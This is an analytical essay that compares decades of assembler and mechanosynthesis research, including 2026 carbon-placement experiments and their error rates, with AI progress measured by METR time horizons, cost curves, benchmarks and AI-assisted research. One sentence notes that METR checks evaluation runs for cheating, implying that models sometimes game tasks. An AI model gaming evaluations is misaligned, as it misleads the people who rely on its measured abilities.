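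Revenue can also fall short of expectations while AI systems improve. If several companies sell equally capable models, competition may push prices down until customers get most of the benefit. Still, AI revenue is better evidence about AI than the trillion-dollar total was about nanotechnology, because customers are paying to use the models. OpenAI's annualised revenue grew from about $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025. Forecasters should be as suspicious of wider totals for "AI-enabled" products as of nanotechnology totals that counted Chevrolet Impalas, since the AI totals could include the full price of every phone with an AI feature.

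The Bank's own report shows that the three can move independently. It describes repeated swings in investors' expectations of AI companies' earnings, but also says that the most advanced AI systems had kept improving since July. In one week that November, companies in the Nasdaq share index lost more than $4 trillion of market value, though the models' capabilities had not changed. The companies soon regained some of that value.

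The Californian nanotechnology company Nanosys is a smaller example. It planned to sell shares to the public in 2004, when it had no product on the market, and cancelled the sale that August. About ten years later, its quantum dots, tiny crystals that emit light of a precise colour, were improving the screens of tablets and televisions. An investor who rejected the shares in 2004 could have been right that they were overpriced and still have underestimated the technology.

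### Whether a crash would slow AI

Falling valuations could still slow capability gains later, because developers need money to train larger models. Effective compute grew roughly tenfold a year, and better algorithms supplied only about a factor of three of that growth. The rest came from using more computation. If a crash stopped the growth in computation but algorithms kept improving at the same rate, a thousandfold increase in effective compute would take a little over six years instead of about three.

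The delay could be longer, because researchers also need computation to test new algorithms. If a shortage of computation slowed algorithmic progress from a threefold to a twofold improvement each year, the same increase would take ten years. Earlier collapses in AI funding also pushed many researchers into narrower work.

There is also a good case that a crash would do much less damage. The Nasdaq index lost more than three-quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002, yet the number of internet users grew from about 400 million in 2000 to about a billion in 2005. Bankrupt telecommunications companies left behind fibre-optic cables that others bought cheaply. AI chips would also keep working after their owners failed, though they become outdated within several years, while cables can stay useful for decades. The richest technology companies could keep funding research with money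 from their other businesses, and governments might support AI for military reasons.

Research on other technologies has continued after disappointment. In 2010 Annette Ruef and Jochen Markard found that development of fuel cells for heating and powering buildings had continued after press coverage rose and then collapsed. Nanotechnology research also continued through the financial crisis, with worldwide public and private spending rising from about $15 billion in 2008 to $18.5 billion in 2012. But governments paid for much of that research, while the leading AI companies depend mainly on private money, so AI is probably more vulnerable to disappointment.

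A crash that lowers share prices but leaves companies able to borrow and spend might hardly slow AI progress. If lenders stay away for several years, though, the calculation above suggests that progress could take two or three times as long. A forecaster can give one date that assumes spending on training keeps growing and another that assumes it stops growing, with a probability for each. After a crash, the forecaster should check how much computation developers are still buying before changing the forecast.

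## What laboratory work on positioned chemistry has achieved

Forecasters can judge how close anyone has come to building an assembler only from experiments in which someone tried to position reactive atoms and bond them, not from budgets or market totals. There have been few such experiments. Physicists could drag atoms across a surface by 1989, but nobody published a reliable way to place carbon atoms by mechanical force until 2026.

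### Dragging, pulling and swapping atoms

Most of these experiments used a scanning tunnelling microscope. Its sharp metal tip hovers less than a nanometre above a surface while a small voltage drives electrons across the gap. The current falls so steeply with distance that a computer can use it to map individual atoms. The tip can also move atoms. In work published in 1990, Donald Eigler and Erhard Schweizer used it to drag xenon atoms across very cold nickel to spell "IBM". They could put the atoms where they wanted but had not made any of them bond, because xenon hardly reacts with anything and the atoms only rested on the metal.

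During the 1990s experimenters learned to break strong bonds, using electrons from the tip of a scanning tunneling microscope to knock chosen hydrogen atoms off a silicon surface. Other groups then let a gas react with the bare spots and built transistors around single atoms, as Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues explain in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025). But the gas molecules land in random orientations, and researchers have used the method to place only a few elements with atomic precision, including phosphorus and arsenic.

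Mechanosynthesis is more demanding, because the motion of the tool has to make or break the bond. In 2003 Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues did this with an atomic force microscope, which measures the force on its tip instead of a current. They pressed the tip gently onto a chosen silicon atom and pulled the atom out of the surface. They also put an atom back into a gap. Five years later Yoshiaki Sugimoto and colleagues swapped atoms between a tip and a surface to write the letters "Si". Both experiments achieved mechanosynthesis, but the experimenters had little control over how the atoms at the end of the tip were arranged. A manufacturer would need to know that arrangement, since the end of the tip is one of the two reactants.

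### Why diamond defeated a plan that worked in simulation

Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, meanwhile, were designing tools by computer. In 2004 they and two colleagues simulated a tool made of diamond-like cages that held a pair of carbon atoms between two germanium atoms. The tool bonded the pair to a diamond surface easily, but in four out of five runs the pair came off again when the tool was pulled away, because it could reach a lower energy by leaving with the tool. According to the Foresight Institute's *Diamond mechanosynthesis modeled on 200-atom surface*, a larger simulation took more than 100,000 hours of processor time, and in it the germanium tool left its carbon on the diamond both at room temperature and at 80 kelvin. By September 2007 Freitas and Merkle had analysed 65 reaction sequences for a set of nine tools that could, in theory, build diamond, carbon nanotubes and the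 tools themselves.

The physicist Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham agreed to test the idea, although he had started as a critic. In his correspondence with supporters, he had asked how an experimenter would find one of these tiny tools with another. He had also warned that good tips take a lot of time and patience, and that many of his own experiments had failed when a molecule stuck to the tip. A British research council gave him £1.53 million (about $3 million at the time) over five years. The Nanofactory Collaboration (2008) announced that he would lead a postdoctoral researcher and four doctoral students, and that nobody had rigorously tested such simulations before. Work began in October 2008, four months after Freitas and Merkle had described the known obstacles as research challenges.

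After ten months the team had only a few poorly resolved images of a diamond surface. It never tried to place carbon there, and after about a year it switched to silicon.

Moriarty later explained that the trouble lay in preparing the tip and the surface. A microscope tip often loses its shape when it touches something. On silicon, an experimenter can usually restore it within the same experiment by applying a voltage pulse or pushing the tip gently into the surface, which leaves silicon atoms on its end. Diamond is too hard for this, so the experimenter has to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there, bring it back to the diamond and start again. Diamond surfaces also take a lot of work to prepare, whereas heating silicon to about 1,200°C with an electric current routinely produces wide, flat terraces of atoms.

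The simulations did not cover any of this. In a simulation, the programmer specifies the position of every atom in the tool and the surface, then calculates what happens as they meet. At Nottingham, the team had to create that starting arrangement and confirm it by imaging. The calculations could have been perfectly accurate about the reaction without showing that the experiment would stall before reaching it.

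The group did much better on silicon, where it used a tip to flip pairs of surface atoms from one tilt to the other. This was chemistry controlled by force alone, but it didn't add any atoms.

### Turning the microscope upside down

At CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company that employs former collaborators of Freitas and Merkle and publishes with both men, Barrera and colleagues got around the problem of the unknown tip by swapping the roles of the tip and the surface. Their moving probe is a silicon pyramid about 200 micrometres tall. Heating it to 1,200°C leaves a clean, flat terrace of atoms tens of nanometres across at its top, and the team can reheat the same probe at least a dozen times. Thousands of identical molecules stand on the opposite surface, and each does the job of a sharp tip. As the probe moves over a molecule, the current through that molecule produces an image of the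 probe's flat end.

The team also builds its structures on the flat end. If one molecule is used up in a reaction, the operator moves the probe to a fresh one and looks at the same atoms again. This is like changing an ordinary microscope's tip in the middle of an experiment and still being able to find the same spot.

Each molecule is a small adamantane-type cage with one carbon atom replaced by germanium. Three short legs attach it to the silicon below. On top are two carbon atoms in a line, capped with iodine to keep them from reacting too early. The team raises the voltage to remove the iodine, which exposes a carbon atom that will bond to almost anything nearby.

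The team first tried removing hydrogen. The operator lined up an uncapped molecule with one hydrogen atom on the probe, set the voltage to zero and brought the two together, first by 200 picometres (a picometre is a thousandth of a nanometre) and then by 50 more at each attempt. At 350 picometres the hydrogen moved across. According to the calculations, moving them closer was enough because the energy barrier, about 1.2 electronvolts when the surfaces are far apart, shrinks as they approach and finally disappears. The hydrogen ends up about two electronvolts lower in energy on the carbon. The team succeeded in 27 of 28 trials.

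All this happens in an ultra-high vacuum, which keeps stray gas from reacting with the exposed carbon, and at 4 kelvin (−269°C). The cold makes positioning much easier. By Drexler's formula, thermal motion moves a tool of a given stiffness less than an eighth as far at 4 kelvin as at room temperature. Drexler's machines were supposed to work without such cooling.

### Placing carbon on silicon

In May 2026 the company reported that it could also add atoms (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*). The researchers began with silicon covered in hydrogen, which keeps the surface from reacting. They used voltage pulses to remove two hydrogen atoms on opposite sides of a groove between rows of silicon, leaving two reactive spots. They then moved an uncapped molecule under these spots, set the voltage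 to zero and closed the gap in steps of 50 picometres.

According to their simulations, the end carbon first bonds to one of the silicon atoms. As the operator pulls the surfaces apart, the bond between the carbon and the tool's germanium snaps. The two carbon atoms stay behind, tilt over the groove and bond to the other reactive spot. Calculations could not confidently predict which bond would break during the retreat. They put the two at almost equal strength, with the germanium–carbon bond at 5.200 electronvolts and the silicon–carbon bond at 5.139. That difference slightly favours the carbon staying on the tool, but in the laboratory it nearly always came off.

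The team repeated the operation to draw an X from nine two-carbon units, and the units stayed in place for days to weeks. It also placed new carbon on top of carbon that was already there, turning a two-carbon unit into a chain of four atoms bonded to the silicon at both ends. Nobody had reported that structure before. The most demanding sequence put two such chains side by side, eight carbon atoms in all:

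| Placement | Structure afterwards | Successes | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | One two-carbon unit | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Second | Two units side by side | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Third | One unit extended to four carbons | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Fourth | Both units extended to four carbons | 27 of 32 | 84% |

If the team made one attempt at each placement and corrected nothing, its chance of completing the pattern would be

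0.934 × 0.973 × 0.918 × 0.844 = 0.70

or about 70 percent.

The last step had the lowest yield, although with only 32 attempts the true figure could be anywhere from 68 to 93 percent. Cowie and colleagues suggest that either the tool or the new chain may form an unwanted bond with the finished chain beside it. If crowding is the cause, it would make solid objects harder to build, because almost every atom in a block of diamond has close neighbours.

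Among the other failures, the tool pulled off a nearby hydrogen atom instead of depositing its carbon in nine of the 351 attempts, and eleven more attempts ended in one-off results that nobody could explain. Heat cannot have caused many of these failures, because at 4 kelvin it could hardly ever supply even a twentieth of an electronvolt. The thermal part of Drexler's error calculation would predict practically no mistakes, so an engineer who relied on it alone would have been far too optimistic. Cowie and colleagues list other possible causes of the hydrogen errors, such as sideways bending of the tool, imperfect aim, and hydrogen crossing the barrier by quantum tunnelling.

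All 47 authors work for the company, which treats its underlying data as intellectual property, so it would be useful for another laboratory to repeat the work. The team identified its products mainly by comparing microscope images with simulated ones. In July 2026 some of the same researchers added a second line of evidence by producing two-carbon units a different way, using electrons to knock the hydrogen off acetylene and ethylene. Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, a page on company chemist Damian Allis's website, explains that the aim was to make the same structure by a method that could fail in different ways.

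### Redesigning a tool

The pattern of reactive spots on the surface mattered as much as the tool. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the same molecule on bare silicon, where every atom is reactive. The molecule left its carbon on the surface in only 107 of 197 attempts, or 54 percent. The most common other outcome was that the carbon stayed on the tool and took a silicon atom with it. The team could work toward a particular structure for only about five operations before losing control. This is unsurprising, since at a 54 percent success rate, five planned results in a row would happen about one time in twenty.

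The team then tried to make silicon removal the only outcome. It replaced the germanium atom in the cage with carbon, because a carbon–carbon bond is stronger and should keep the tool from releasing its load. It also shortened the legs so that the molecule could stand in fewer positions. The new tool removed silicon in 63 of 63 trials at 4 kelvin and 100 of 100 at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. The researchers used it to cut an L shape about ten atoms in size. In another experiment, one operation left a loose silicon atom on the surface, which they noticed and removed with the next tool.

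This may be the most encouraging result of the series for Drexler's supporters, because the chemists reasoned about bond strengths, changed the molecule accordingly, and got the behaviour they wanted. However, a tool that failed 1.8 percent of the time would have about a one-in-twenty chance of producing 163 successes in a row, so the run does not show that the tool is perfect.

### How far this is from a manipulator arm

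The arm in *Nanosystems* contains about four million atoms. At two atoms per placement, a team would need two million placements. If a single uncorrected mistake ruined the arm, an even chance of success would require an error rate e for which

(1 − e)^2,000,000 = 0.5

so e is about 0.00000035, or 3.5 errors in ten million placements. Across the four steps in the table, the team failed 24 times in 351, or nearly 7 percent. It would have to cut its error rate by a factor of about 200,000. With the present average, even a sequence of 100 placements would succeed only about once in 1,200 tries.

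Correcting errors would help a great deal, and the new microscope is suited to it because the operator looks at the result after every step. But the operator would have to catch nearly every error, and the team would need a tool to undo each kind. The team has shown that it can remove a stray silicon atom, but not that it can remove a misplaced carbon chain and restore the surface underneath. An arm might also tolerate some misplaced atoms, which would relax the requirement, though nobody can say by how much without a detailed design.

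Measuring such a low error rate would be a large project in itself. To be reasonably sure that a tool fails fewer than 3.5 times in ten million attempts, experimenters would need more than eight million successes in a row.

Speed is another obstacle. If each placement took an hour, one microscope would need about 228 years to build the arm, while Drexler assumed a million operations a second. The microscope also uses up a molecule with every placement, so a factory would have to reload its tools, which the company has not yet demonstrated. It would also have to run huge numbers of them in parallel.

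### What remains of Smalley's objections

These experiments refute Smalley's general claims about fingers. A single tool placed carbon at a chosen site, with no extra fingers to control the neighbouring atoms. It released the carbon more than nine times in ten. It needed no water or enzyme, and the decisive step used no electric current, which experimenters had needed in 2000 to join molecules with a tip. *Mechanosynthesis*, an article from the cryonics publication Biostasis, describes the finger problems as "design problems rather than fundamental prohibitions". That conclusion seems right, although cryonics supporters have a strong interest in it because they hope that molecular machines will one day repair frozen patients.

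The sticky fingers problem was still real. On bare silicon the tool often failed to release its carbon, as Smalley had predicted, and the team solved this for one surface by preparing the site in advance. Smalley's better objection, that very few reactions would be reliable, also still stands. As of 2026 the published reactions are removing hydrogen, removing silicon, adding two carbons to silicon, and adding two carbons to two other carbons. Smalley can no longer be right that no such reactions exist, but a machine that builds diamond would need many more.

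Drexler's case looks stronger on the first of the four meanings of "feasible", that physics permits the device, or at least its central operation. The results give much less evidence about the other three. The company worked on silicon rather than diamond, at 4 to 77 kelvin, with a room-sized positioning apparatus, and its longest carbon chain has four atoms. It also took Freitas and Merkle's direct route, so its results give little evidence about Drexler's route through designed proteins, which AI systems can now help produce.

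People close to the company have described its progress in very different ways. Allis's biography on Somewhereville credits the 2026 results with "resolving a feasibility debate" more than three decades old. Yet in Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), he wrote that designing the molecules had partly meant identifying "where one should start walking in the first place". Wang, one of the company's first investors, estimated in *Practical Molecular Nanotechnology Tools Proven to Precisely Move Hundreds of Carbon Dimers* that published work had demonstrated, or strongly implied, 60 to 70 percent of a roadmap's early requirements for molecular tools. His percentage counts requirements without weighing how hard each one is, so it does not measure the share of the total work completed.

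### The field that looked dead in 2023

In 2023 a computational physicist reviewed this research and judged it "fairly dead". He could find almost no publications after 2013, and nobody had placed even a few carbon atoms on diamond. He guessed that a nanofactory was at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if one was ever built. Moriarty told him that nobody had used a scanning probe to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure.

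The first part of this judgement was out of date within three years. The company had been working on the problem privately all along. A reader of scientific journals could not have known about its results, but the Canadian government had announced support for the project in 2019. Someone who searched for grants and job advertisements as well as papers would have found dozens of people working on it. AI forecasters face a similar difficulty with laboratories that hold back their strongest models.

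The rest of the 2023 judgement has held up better. The physicist had allowed that a new technique might revive the field, and that is roughly what happened, though on silicon. By December 2026 nobody had published work that placed carbon on diamond, and the new results are consistent with a wait of several decades for a nanofactory.

### How much of the delay was lack of money

Supporters of the assembler have long blamed its delay on a lack of funding, and they are right that spending was tiny. The Nanofactory Collaboration valued its members' donated time and equipment at about $200,000 a year from 2001 to 2007 and $800,000 a year from 2008 to 2010, less than $4 million in total. It thought $1 million to $5 million a year would have been ideal.

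The Ottawa company comes close to a test of what money can do. It began as Nanofactory Corporation, a small Californian firm that Allis joined in 2008. According to Allis, the Canadian Bank Note Company, which prints currency and passports, bought the firm in 2017 in the hope of developing security features that no counterfeiter could copy. The Government of Canada promised C$40 million towards a C$220 million project in *Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader* (2019). The project's total budget was roughly US$170 million, nearly seven times the highest figure that the Nanofactory Collaboration had called ideal for a five-year effort. Gordon McKechnie, a senior vice-president of the bank note company, told Henderson (2019), in *Canadian Bank Note Company poised for further diversification*, that people had discussed the idea since the 1950s but "no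 one has been prepared to throw the money at it".

The company achieved more in mechanosynthesis than all the unpaid collaborators before it, and money clearly helped. It let the company hire chemists to make new molecules, build its own microscopes and keep going for years without publishing, which Moriarty's team of six could not have done.

The work also took longer than the company expected. In July 2019 McKechnie said the company would probably be able to show "within the next year or two" that such manufacturing was possible (*Ottawa nano-tech firm lands $40M from feds to manufacture better bills*, Ottawa Business Journal). The hydrogen results appeared in December 2025 and the carbon results the following May. The company may have had them earlier and kept them secret, so these dates may exaggerate the delay somewhat. But the plan was to commercialise the technology within five years,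 and seven years later the company was reporting patterns of a few carbon atoms.

Moriarty's project at Nottingham is further evidence that the work was hard. He gave up on diamond with about four years of funding left, so he had not run out of money, though a larger grant might have let him keep a second team on it. Microscopists had also been trying for decades, for reasons unrelated to assemblers, to solve the underlying problem of controlling the atoms on both sides of the gap. Barrera and colleagues call this a longstanding challenge.

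Freitas once published a schedule for a fully funded programme. According to the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, he expected the programme to place carbon on diamond by the end of year 5 and to produce a desktop nanofactory in year 16, at a cost of about $900 million. He warned that a poorly focused project could easily take twice as long and cost ten times as much.

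Suppose that a government had started such a programme in 1992, when Gore questioned Drexler, and that it had progressed at the company's pace. The company needed about nine years from the 2017 purchase to place carbon. If everything after that had gone to Freitas's schedule, the nanofactory would have followed eleven years later, in 2012. This would have missed the 2007 date that Drexler gave the Senate but met his date of 2015. If the later stages had overrun in the same proportion as the first, the whole programme would have taken

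16 × 9/5 = 29 years

and finished in 2021. Counting from 2008, when the small firm was already at work, the first stage took 18 years, and the same method gives about 2050.

Even these dates are optimistic. The company placed its carbon on silicon, so it has not yet reached Freitas's first milestone, and a team in 1992 would have had much weaker computers and microscopes. More money would probably have brought the 2026 results forward by years, perhaps a decade or two, but it probably would not have produced a nanofactory by the dates forecasters gave in the 1990s.

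### Forecasting before anyone has tried

Nearly all forecasts of when assemblers would arrive date from before October 2008, when the first team tried to build on diamond. Forecasters could reason about reactions and factories, but no one knew from experience how long even one step would take. The Nanofactory Collaboration's own timetable, which assumed ideal funding, had factories of many parallel tools in sight by 2023 and commercial nanofactories by 2030.

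People who plan untried work tend to give each step the time it will take if nothing unexpected happens. An example with invented numbers shows how badly this can go wrong. Suppose a project has 16 steps, each of which should take a year, and each has a one-in-five chance of hiding an obstacle that costs ten more years. One year is a sensible guess for any single step. But the chance that all 16 go smoothly is 0.8^16, or about 3 percent, and the average duration is

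16 + 16 × 0.2 × 10 = 48 years

A forecaster who adds up the sensible guesses gets 16.

Moriarty used microscope tips every day, so he had warned about problems with them years before they stalled his own experiment. A forecaster in 2005 could have learned more from asking five people who ran such microscopes what usually goes wrong than from another 100,000 hours of simulation. Once somebody has finished a step, comparing the time it took with the time planned also gives a first estimate of how much to extend the schedule for the remaining steps.

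AI forecasters can apply this by separating steps that someone has already carried out from steps that are only planned. Developers have trained larger models many times and know roughly how long it takes and what it costs. Nobody has run a chip factory or a chemistry laboratory for years without human workers. A forecast that depends on AI doing so by a certain date needs a much wider range, even if every step looks sound on paper.

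## Why AI progress has been faster and easier to measure

AI developers have completed many more steps than assembler researchers, so they know much more about how long the next one might take. They can test each model within weeks, and its revenue helps fund a larger one. Drexler expected each step towards assemblers to pay for itself in a similar way, but that never began to happen.

### How partial systems pay for better ones

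Developers could sell early chatbots even though the chatbots often made mistakes, and companies now pay for agents that write software. Nobody could sell part of an assembler, because a microscope that places a few carbon atoms makes nothing a customer would want.

Sales then help to pay for larger models. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, admitted in August 2026 that AI revenue could not yet support capital spending, as Bao Yilong (2026) reported for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Sekhon said the core case for investing was that AI would learn to build better versions of itself, so funding for larger models depends partly on a forecast. In nanotechnology, companies that sold sunscreen or stain-resistant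 trousers had no reason to spend their profits on positioning reactive molecules.

AI researchers also run most of their experiments in software. They can try a new training method on a small model, run many variants at once and copy the best one exactly. Freitas and Merkle could simulate reactions, but testing one required a physical tip and diamond surface. Moriarty's team tried to do this and failed.

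Finally, developers can score the result. The evaluator METR usually gives a model six attempts at each of its tasks, about 1,000 runs in all. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says the runs should take about a day, but fixing problems and checking for cheating extend this to a week or two. Assembler researchers had no agreed test, so nobody could say how much closer a year's work had brought them to an assembler.

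The loop becomes stronger if the models help with the research. Drexler expected assemblers to build better assemblers, but that process could not start until somebody built the first one. Language models began writing software for their own developers while still far from transformative AI.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve that shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. One way to write the curve is

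P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and b describes how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half for any b. If b is 1 and the horizon is eight hours, the model should succeed on 80 percent of two-hour tasks and 20 percent of 32-hour tasks.

An eight-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish them several times faster. A model with that horizon can't necessarily do every eight-hour job. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers, who lack an experienced employee's knowledge of a project. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it solved about a third on every attempt, failed about a third on every attempt, and solved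 the rest only some of the time.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. Those two figures alone would give a doubling time of 4.2 months, but the comparison is rough because they come from different sets of tasks.

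### Falling costs and rising scores

Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) falls about 13-fold a year. As costs fall, developers can sell to more customers and run more experiments on the same chips.

How fast the cost of AI falls depends heavily on the test. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall. At a steady 13-fold a year, the cost would have fallen only about 47-fold in 18 months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier research in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and only 3.23-fold on another. A forecaster who relied on one of these benchmarks would predict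 a very different date for AI becoming cheaper than human labour than one who relied on the other.

Scores have also risen quickly. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

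### How the doubling time changes a forecast

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when the time horizon will reach 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. If d is the doubling time, h the present horizon and H the target, the wait is

wait = d × log₂(H / h)

Going from 27 hours to 2,000 hours takes about 6.2 doublings. METR's original trend for 2019 to 2025 had a doubling time of about seven months. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at around 135 days for the first part of 2025. The table starts from November 2026 and adds an invented slowdown for comparison.

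| Doubling time | Where the rate comes from | Wait | Date for 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | METR, November 2026 | 22 months | Autumn 2028 |
| 135 days | First part of 2025 | 28 months | March 2029 |
| 7 months | Trend from 2019 to 2025 | 43 months | Mid-2030 |
| 12 months | Invented slowdown | 75 months | Early 2033 |

Errors in the current time horizon have little effect on the forecast date for reaching a longer one. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in those human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the current pace that would move the forecast date by only about four months.

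The required reliability matters more. If b is 1, a model needs a horizon 99 times as long as a task to succeed at it 99 percent of the time. That takes another 6.6 doublings, or about two years at the current pace. METR does not publish 99 percent horizons, because measuring them accurately would require many more tasks, most of them very short. The extra two years therefore depend on a part of the curve that METR has not measured well.

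Nobody knows which doubling time will hold. *METR Time Horizons* argues that growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (rewarding a model's successful attempts) takes up a sizable share of spending on computation. Suppose a developer raises reinforcement learning from 1 percent of its computation to 50 percent. It gets fifty times as much reinforcement learning without a larger budget, but it can do this only once. As of November, METR's figures showed no slowdown.

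Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report and now works at METR, published a trend forecast in January 2026. The longest time horizon was then about five hours, and she extended the trend to a median of 24 hours for the end of the year. Weeks later, METR estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In March she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecast already felt much too conservative. By November the longest horizon was 27 hours, quite close to her original median. METR had changed the tasks in the meantime, so the result doesn't cleanly confirm the January forecast, but she had learned a good deal about its accuracy within a year.

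### Where trend lines mislead

A benchmark saturates when models solve nearly all of it. FrontierMath Tier 4 scores rose by an average of 6.6 percentage points a month, and a forecaster who extended that trend would have predicted an impossible score above 100 percent by October 2026. A score of 97.6 percent also leaves almost no room to measure how much better a later model is.

Time horizons have no fixed ceiling, but evaluators need longer tasks to measure longer horizons. METR's 95 percent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because few of METR's tasks were long enough to be difficult for the model. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the others. Longer tasks are also expensive to test, since two professionals who each attempted fifty 32-hour tasks would need 3,200 hours in total.

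Even with perfect measurements, equal steps on a chart may not be equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI, so raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. This could have exaggerated early growth, but it can't explain growth since March 2025, because the best models had already passed that range. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more generally that no measure of AI has a unit that always represents the same amount of improvement, the way a degree Celsius does for temperature. This objection weakens claims that AI is improving "exponentially", but a forecaster can still predict when a model will pass a specified test.

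The choice of tasks is a more serious problem. Developers can use reinforcement learning most easily where a computer can check the answer, and evaluators prefer the same tasks because they are easy to score. Epoch AI found that the acceleration in AI capabilities showed up mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

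METR has begun testing such work. In one exercise, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving, and METR rated the latest designs "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier models had been clearly below it. Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's own capabilities index.

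OpenAI and Google have published internal data that give a better idea of the size of the gap between benchmark results and performance at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with results on tasks that staff at the two companies gave to AI. At 80 percent reliability, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. By Naam's figures, OpenAI's models could reliably handle only internal tasks that would take a person about 12 minutes or less.

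If the gap stayed at 33-fold, real work would trail the benchmark trend by about five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace. Naam found that the gap widened between June and October 2026. If it kept widening, the delay would grow too.

The office data may understate what the models can do. Some requests may be impossible or too vague for anyone to complete. If 15 percent of requests are like this, a model has to succeed on 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. Staff also give models more complex work as the models improve, so the internal test may be getting harder. But these problems would have to be very large to explain a 33-fold difference. Forecasters predicting economic effects should still give the office data considerable weight.

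### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

AI research mixes tasks that computers can check with tasks that need judgement. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on its new model, concluded that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression in an interview published on November 29. He called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's recent gains and faster releases. Google had released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks.

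The statements are less contradictory than they look. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) points out that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs without people. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) gives figures from Google's report that fit both accounts. AI wrote more than 75 percent of the lab's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

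AI could also contribute a lot to progress without speeding it up. If each improvement is harder to find than the one before, a lab may need AI's help just to keep its usual pace. Google's internal capability index had been rising steadily, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), and the company credited the new model's above-trend score to more computation and organisational investment. Incentives may also have influenced what Google emphasised. A company has a reason to sound reassuring in a safety report, and a chief executive whose parent company is spending about $205 billion on infrastructure in one year has a reason to impress investors.

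A simple formula shows how a lab can automate much of its work and speed up only a little. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI does it ten times faster, the project finishes only 1.8 times faster. Even instant coding would only double the speed unless it also shortened the rest of the work. Researchers still have to choose problems, wait for large training runs and interpret the results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that staff were writing code faster and running more experiments, but that overall progress probably would not keep up with those measures.

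The strongest published evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic. METR, which had unusually deep access to the company, estimated that its models' capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR also found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

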